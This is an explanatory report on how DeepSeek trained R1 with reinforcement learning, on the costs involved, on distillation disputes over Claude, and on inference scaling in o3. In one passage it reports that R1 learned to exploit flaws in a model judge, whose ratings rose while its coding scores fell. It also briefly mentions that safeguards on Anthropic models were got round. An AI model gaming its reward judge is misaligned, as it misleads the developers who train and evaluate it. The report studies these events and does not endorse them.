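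Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models built on this base. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning and saw no worked examples of reasoning in between. Each step of its training had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 answers in all. An answer could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536.
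2. A program scored every answer by fixed rules. For mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and for programming it ran the code against a set of tests. Answers also earned credit for putting the reasoning and the result in the right places.
3. The algorithm compared each answer with the other 15 answers to the same question: advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
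4. The algorithm adjusted the weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. Built-in limits kept any single step from changing the model too much.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve the questions some, but not all, of the time.

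DeepSeek calls this method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average score, which saves memory and computing. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on a smaller model, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so DeepSeek benefited mainly from needing less hardware and less tuning.

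R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and generated about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although the scoring rules didn't reward length, and it checked and corrected its own work more often. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, both the scores and the length of the answers jumped. Part of the gain therefore comes from extra computing every time someone uses the model.

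R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. It next trained on about 800,000 selected examples, followed by a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

### Scores before and after

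The table gives the scores Guo and colleagues report for V3's chat version, the two reasoning models and the December 2024 version of o1.

| Test | V3 (chat) | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
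| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA, factual recall | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The comparison with the V3 column understates what reinforcement learning added, because DeepSeek had already trained V3's chat version on outputs from an earlier model in the R1 series. That training probably explains much of the difference between the chat version's 39.2% on AIME and the base model's 15.6%.

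Some of the test questions may also have been in the training data. DeepSeek removed passages that matched them word for word, but Guo and colleagues concede that paraphrases could have remained. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after V3's training data cutoff is a better check. V3 scored 43.2% on it and R1 scored 78.8%.

Gains were largest on tasks where a program can check the answer quickly. Software repair improved by only seven points, and Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on it because each attempt takes so long to evaluate. R1 stayed 17 points behind o1 on factual recall. Practice at mathematics and code teaches a model few new facts, so a developer that wants a more knowledgeable model still has to improve the base model.

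### What the $294,000 paid for

The January 2025 version of the paper gave no cost for R1. DeepSeek disclosed one that September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version. News outlets around the world reported the figure, under headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. It covers only the last three rows of this table, which combines DeepSeek's two accounts. Both accounts assume an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

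| Stage | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,048 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training V3 to handle longer texts | not stated | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| R1-Zero | 512, for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512, for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Training R1 from scratch would have cost about $5.9 million for the final runs alone, with the reasoning training accounting for $294,000, or 5%. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported at the time that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

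Even the larger sum is incomplete. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and trial runs from its total, and Guo and colleagues give no hours for their preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion weights, which used older A100 chips. These omissions could be large. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments. If DeepSeek divided its compute the same way, the published hours are less than half of the total. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates of V3's cost ranging from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

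The low figure still applies to a developer that already has the base model, the method and the staff. Such a developer needs very little more hardware to add the reasoning. Anthropic's 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 have about 300 MW of power, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 512 chips would draw about 0.7 MW, and the 2,048 that trained V3 would draw less than 3 MW. Epoch AI's satellite analysts struggle to find sites below 100 MW.

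### R1 and o1 in FLOP

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOP per active weight per token. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10^24 for R1. It also gives 4 × 10^25 for o1, but labels this a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute.

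If both figures are right, DeepSeek matched o1 on mathematics and programming with a tenth of the compute. Most of that difference must come from the base models, because post-training is a small part of both totals. R1 was also a catch-up gain, because DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked. Several other laboratories also followed OpenAI within months.

The totals for R1 and V3 are both well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who considered only FLOP would have had no reason to examine either model and could barely have told them apart.

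### Worth ten times the training compute

OpenAI made the frontier gain with o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates the size of that gain. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of the model without reasoning training. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

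The gain from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Other pairs of models and two mathematics tests gave gains from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

Users can switch off extended reasoning in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which helped to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Epoch AI compared both settings with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the two effects multiply, a tenfold total gain means a factor of roughly 3 from each. This split overstates training's contribution, because even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

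These numbers are rough because each curve is based on a handful of models, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Epoch AI did not attempt the calculation for R1, partly because V3 had already learned from an R1-series model. The tests also over-represent subjects with checkable answers. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken.

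Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but April 2024 is five months before o1, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain it.

### GPT-5 and the return to larger runs

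OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a more striking case than R1 because it was the company's new flagship. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, but did better on many tasks, including coding.

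Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with a simplified budget. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training compute as on post-training compute, for example $200 million and $2 million. With the new reasoning methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform equally well. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time than competition from Anthropic and others allowed.

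OpenAI kept growing even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted. Outsiders would have seen OpenAI's hardware growing throughout, and would have been misled only if they had judged the model by the size of its training run.

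Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would reverse the decline, and it did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its largest training project so far. Lü (2026), in the Chinese business news service Yicai, cites Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice president of research, as saying that the company used more than 100,000 processors to pre-train it at the Stargate data centre in Texas. That is close to the number of chips in the first cluster at Colossus 2, which had about 239 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists Astra at 166 points on the capabilities index, against 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The four-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the extra hardware, because OpenAI also changed its methods.

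### What the training looks like from outside

Generating answers (inference) usually takes most of the chip time in a reinforcement learning run, even though training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. A model has to generate tokens one at a time, which leaves the chips waiting for data from memory, but it can process a finished answer all at once. R1's reinforcement learning therefore probably accounted for a smaller share of the project's total FLOP than its 5% of chip-hours suggests.

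Satellite images don't show this training, but logs of the chips' memory use might. DeepSeek's software cleared the model from memory after most phases of each training cycle, and an operator who kept such logs could have spotted the pattern.

Newer set-ups have a less regular pattern of activity. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had some chips write answers continuously while others did the training. The chips writing answers ran ordinary inference software and differed from chips serving customers mainly in that they kept receiving new weights. A cloud company that saw only those chips would have little reason to suspect training.

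### How far reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on finding out how the gains grow with compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

gain after compute C = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

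R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling that share approaches. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so the second tenfold increase in compute adds little.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results fell close to it. Such forecasts let a developer drop a poor method before paying for a full run.

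The height of the ceiling depends on the method. Most of the common refinements that Khatri and colleagues tested made the model approach its ceiling faster without raising it much. A few did raise it, including a small technical repair that no outsider could have observed. The software that writes answers and the software that trains the model on them round numbers slightly differently, and calculating the model's last layer more precisely to reduce this mismatch raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

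The curve describes one model training on one fixed set of questions, where the share solved can never exceed 100%, so it does not show a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Harder questions or a new subject would produce a new curve. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines the related problem of how best to scale the compute spent on writing answers.

Two other limits affect what outsiders can see. Larger models reached higher ceilings in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, which gives developers a reason to return to large pre-training runs. Checkable answers are also scarce outside mathematics, programming and similar fields. When Guo and colleagues used another model to judge how helpful R1's answers were, the ratings kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell, because R1 was learning to exploit flaws in the judge. They used this kind of scoring only in the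 last 400 training steps.

Post-training now also takes substantial compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months and need ten times as much compute as pre-training after twelve. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year.

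A gain that takes as little compute as R1's is available mainly to a developer that has not yet done much reinforcement learning. The leading developers already have, and once post-training rivals pre-training in size, further large increases need more chips or chips taken from other work. Outsiders could see any new buildings put up to house added chips. It is unclear how far the leaders have scaled reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's disclosure about Astra covers only pre-training, and o3 and Grok 4 date from 2025.

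### What governments and markets knew

Senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised" by R1, according to the security news site The Cipher Brief, which Arnold (2025) quotes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had given no warning of DeepSeek's achievement. That is plausible but unproven, since officials' public surprise is weak evidence of what classified reports contained.

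Investors sold technology shares around the world in late January, fearing that cheaper AI would threaten companies such as Nvidia. A month earlier, DeepSeek had published V3's training cost of $5.576 million and the number of chips and hours used. Investors reacted more to the attention R1 received than to any new fact about costs.

The method was public too. DeepSeek had described GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) in February 2024, almost a year before R1. In that paper, GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, a modest gain that gave little hint of what it would do with a much larger base model. DeepSeek had also published its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture was not a surprise, at least in hindsight.

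American officials suspected DeepSeek of holding H100 chips that export rules barred it from buying. Nvidia later confirmed that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before restrictions on them took effect. A perfect count of DeepSeek's chips would have settled that dispute, but officials could not have learned from it that DeepSeek had learned how to train a reasoning model on 512 of them.

Outsiders can also underrate a publicly available model. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* reports that after GPT-5's release, opinion in Washington quickly moved towards calling it a failure and a sign that progress was stalling. The commentary itself ranked GPT-5's stronger versions as the best models in their classes.

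The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, contained the clearest warning about R1. It named the "DeepSeek R1 series", described these models as producing long chains of reasoning, and reported that training on their outputs had notably improved V3. A month before R1's release, the report's readers knew that DeepSeek had a working reasoning model, but they could not have known that it would match o1 or how little compute the last stage of training had taken. DeepSeek did not disclose that amount until September 2025.

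## Training on a stronger model's outputs: DeepSeek-R1 and Claude

DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train six openly released models from Alibaba and Meta to reason, a method called distillation. The best of the six solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 79.8% for R1. A year later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission.

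### Learning from probabilities or from text

A language model chooses each token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 7% to "Sydney" and 3% to everything else. In distillation as researchers first defined it, the student learns to match the whole list. At each position in the text, training reduces this quantity, summed over the vocabulary:

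loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token × log of the student's probability for it)

The student also learns from the 7% for "Sydney", because that figure reflects how nearly right the wrong answer is. Hugging Face used this method in 2019 to make DistilBERT, which had 40% fewer weights than Google's BERT and kept 97% of its score on a set of language tests.

The other kind of distillation uses only the text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the formula shrinks to:

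loss = −log of the student's probability for "Canberra"

The two losses are equivalent when averaged over many of the teacher's answers, but text is noisier, so the student needs more of it. However, any user of the teacher can collect text. Getting the full probabilities normally requires the teacher's weights, because companies that sell access to a model return text and, at most, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

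DeepSeek trained its student models on text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary training on about 800,000 written examples, although an essay by Epoch AI describes the students as learning from R1's full probabilities. Because the method needs only text, a customer of a closed model could have used it too.

### Why copying costs less than trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a good solution before it can learn from it. If it solves a problem once in 16 attempts, most of the computing goes into failures, and the algorithm gets a single score for an answer thousands of tokens long. A student model trained on a stronger model's worked solution gets a target at every token. The mathematics examples from R1 average about 6,100 tokens, so each provides about 6,100 small corrections. The student also doesn't have to generate its own attempts, which is slow.

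Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. They trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, at 512 answers a step, or over five million answers in total. They trained another copy on the examples from R1, going through them two or three times. The first copy scored 47.0% on AIME and the second scored 72.6%.

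They give no cost for training the students, but the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token allows an estimate. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens in total:

6 × 32 billion weights × 4.3 billion tokens × 3 passes ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. A single server with eight H800 chips, running at 40% of their peak, would finish in about nine days.

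The estimate leaves out the teacher model's compute. DeepSeek had already trained V3, applied reinforcement learning to produce R1, and used 5,000 chip-hours to create the examples.

Small models may gain the most from distillation, because reinforcement learning works poorly on them. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% through reinforcement learning. The distilled model of the same size reached 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

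### What the students kept and lost

The table gives scores from *DeepSeek-R1* for the four Qwen students, with three other models for comparison. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most easier than AIME problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
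| Distilled student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

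The largest student uses nearly as many weights per token as R1, so running it takes almost as much compute. But R1 stores 671 billion weights in total, about 21 times as many as the student, and the student still scores within ten points of R1 on every test in the table.

Shrinking the student model reduces its performance least on routine mathematics. The smallest student still solves 83.9% of MATH-500, nine points more than GPT-4o. On AIME it scores little more than a third as high as R1. On GPQA, where guessing among four options earns 25%, R1 scores about 46 points above that level and the smallest student about 9. The mathematics scores of the two smallest students overstate the effect of distillation, because DeepSeek built them on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics.

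The student models were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues expected that adding it would improve the models substantially, so these scores understate what a developer could get from a distilled model.

### How much compute distillation saves

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI interprets the Qwen results as showing that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only severalfold for a given GPQA score. A developer that cares about one narrow skill can therefore save a great deal of compute.

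There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used other methods besides distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall. The Olmo comparison is in training tokens and the OpenAI comparison is in weights, and neither is easy to convert into FLOP.

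Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but doubts that the reduction is tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If Epoch AI is right, distillation would narrow such a gap without closing it. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning entirely. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task takes large-scale trial and error by the model itself.

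### The accusation over Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the three companies had gone through resellers. They mainly targeted Claude's coding, tool use and reasoning over long tasks. Anthropic said they also had Claude grade answers and write practice tasks, both of which a developer can use in its own reinforcement learning.

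The companies' shares were very unequal. Epoch AI estimated what the data was worth using Lambert's suggested figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies that figure to Anthropic's exchange counts.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |

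DeepSeek's students learned from 4.3 billion tokens, so MiniMax would have had about 30 times as much. Epoch AI used a lower count of 10 million exchanges and put MiniMax's total at 100 billion tokens. It agreed with Lambert that that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, allegedly collected only about a third as much as it had generated for R1's students. All these totals depend on the guess about exchange length. In coding work, much of an exchange may also be the customer's own files rather than Claude's output.

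Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through network addresses, account details and evidence from other companies, and had traced DeepSeek's to specific researchers. It has not published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips, so its account deserves some caution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

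OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to a House committee, which described evidence of "ongoing attempts" to distil its models (quoted in Defense One, 2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al.) had already said that V3's pre-training text included web pages with many answers by OpenAI models, but that DeepSeek had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training. That statement doesn't cover post-training or Claude.

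### The dispute in Washington and Beijing

American officials made stronger claims as the year went on. In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation but named no company. He wrote that the copies do not have the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). They may only appear comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International's summary.

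By July, a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Johnson (2026) in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, according to Paganini (2026) in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

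The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on the charge (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and widely used, but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

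No published measurement supports the word "core". In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that Anthropic had by then attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but that the disclosures did not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China went further on 20 November, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had consulted American AI developers, who have an interest in that conclusion, and part of the committees' evidence is classified.

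R1 is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, since its reasoning came mainly from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides weak evidence on the other side. Its founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI's tentative estimate of a several-fold saving remains the most useful one, and it would make distillation an important supplement.

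The government's action has fallen far short of its allegations. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A second, bipartisan bill would have the government's standards agency write guidance for companies, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, October 2026). In mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the first bill. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

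The Commerce Department could also add companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the department had not added any company for distillation by mid-October. Zhipu was already on the list. Anthropic added technical safeguards that make Claude's reasoning harder to collect.

### Who sees the evidence

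Distillation moves much of the computing to someone else's chips. Claude wrote its 16 million answers in data centres that serve Anthropic, so any extra load appeared there, among ordinary customers' traffic. For a model the size of V3, the follower's own training takes about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP per pass over 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the compute used for V3's pre-training. Neither satellite images nor a count of the follower's chips would reveal that training.

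The provider's access records can reveal that someone is training on its model's outputs. A single request looks ordinary, but thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts form a pattern. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. No government had this information about a rival's training project unless Anthropic shared it.

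However, each provider sees only part of the activity, because the accused companies spread it over several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, according to MeriTalk's summary of the agencies' advisory. The agencies therefore asked American companies to share their findings with each other and to watch for unusual patterns of use. Governments also have sources besides the companies. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns, and customer records alone could hardly have established that.

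Records of this kind exist only when the student's developer uses someone else's service. Anyone can download R1's weights and run it as a teacher on their own machines, with access to its full output probabilities, without DeepSeek knowing. A laboratory that distils its own unreleased model leaves no outside record either. The American government can detect Chinese distillation through these records because the best teachers are American and their owners keep the weights private. A Chinese official investigating whether an American laboratory had learned from R1 would have no such records to request.

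The words and phrases that a finished model overuses may hint at which other models' outputs it was trained on. Analysts compare these habits across models, and on one reading of the results, DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this. The web is full of AI-generated text, so a model may pick up another's habits without anyone intending it. DeepSeek raised this possibility about V3.

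### Catching up, withheld models and stolen weights

Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, because the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. A developer can do somewhat better by discarding the teacher's mistakes, as DeepSeek did, or by improving the answers before training on them. Improving the answers also allows a model to learn from its own outputs. Guo and colleagues concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning. In the technical report on its later V4 model, quoted by Lawfare, DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the frontier. Whether a follower can overtake the leading developers depends on how it uses the compute it saves through distillation.

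A leader can try to stop the copying by keeping its best models to itself. Something close to this happened briefly in June 2026, when the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after their release, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Officials reportedly acted because they had found ways around the models' safeguards, not because of distillation. In mid-July, Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, was already describing the curbs as brief. Moonshot was accused of distilling Fable a week later.

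Withholding a model may delay rivals less than its owner hopes. Anthropic judged an earlier model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported five months later that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Zhipu could not have bought Mythos Preview's answers as an ordinary customer, so it must have reached that level largely by other means, perhaps including training on weaker models' outputs. Withholding a model also makes the leader's progress harder to judge, because outsiders cannot test the model.

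Stealing a model's weights would give a rival much more than training on its outputs. The thief would have the whole model, including the broad knowledge that small student models lose, without needing a training run. It could read the full output probabilities, remove the safeguards and continue training from the leader's level. Stored at one byte per weight, a model of V3's size takes up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a few servers can run it. The lag behind the leader would shrink from several months to the time it took to copy the file, and the only direct evidence might be in the victim's network logs.

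## gpt-oss and o3: more capability from longer running time

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it do more computing on each task. AI researchers call this inference scaling. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of a set of puzzles with six attempts at each, and the same model solved 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each. These gains add nothing to a model's training compute, and the extra computing can run on the chips that normally serve customers.

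### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to get more capability from a model is to let it reason for longer. Each token it writes depends on the tokens before it, so extra text gives it room to break a problem into steps, find a mistake and try another approach. An agent, a model that can also use tools such as a programming environment, may do this for hours, running code and reacting to the results. When the history grows too long for the model to read at once, the agent's software summarizes it so the work can continue.

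A developer can instead run many attempts at the same task in parallel and keep the best. This adds little delay, but it requires a way to judge the attempts, such as software tests or another model.

A team of agents combines these methods. One agent divides the job, others work on the parts, and some may check the results. This suits work that can be split into independent parts, such as searching a large program for flaws. It helps less when every step depends on the previous one. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a checker built from that model may miss them.

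Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent and a checker always recognises a correct answer, then:

chance of success in 100 attempts = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Without a checker, the developer has to pick an answer at random, so the chance of picking a right one stays at 2%. Taking the most common answer would help only if the right answer came up more often than any single wrong one, which is unlikely at 2%. A checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones raises the chance to about 29%, because 100 attempts produce on average two right answers and about five wrong ones that pass.

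Failures can also be correlated across attempts. The 2% success rate may be an average over many problems, where the model solves 4% of them half the time and never solves the rest. In that case, more attempts soon stop helping, because the model can't solve more than that 4%.

| Case | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect checker | 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
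| Independent attempts, checker passes 5% of wrong answers | 2% | 15% | 29% | 29% |
| Attempts fail together, perfect checker | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| No checker | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The checking problem affects real agents. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that agents often failed to pick the right answer from their own parallel attempts. Performance also plateaued as single runs got longer.

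### What 172 times the compute bought o3

OpenAI's puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o had solved only 5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, gives o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles.

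| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

An attempt took about 56,000 tokens in either setting, so the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The extra attempts roughly halved the share of puzzles left unsolved. The dozen or so additional solutions cost about $38,000 each, at prices that ARC Prize recalculated in 2025, while a person would solve a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the test's public training puzzles, which may have raised both scores but doesn't explain the difference between them.

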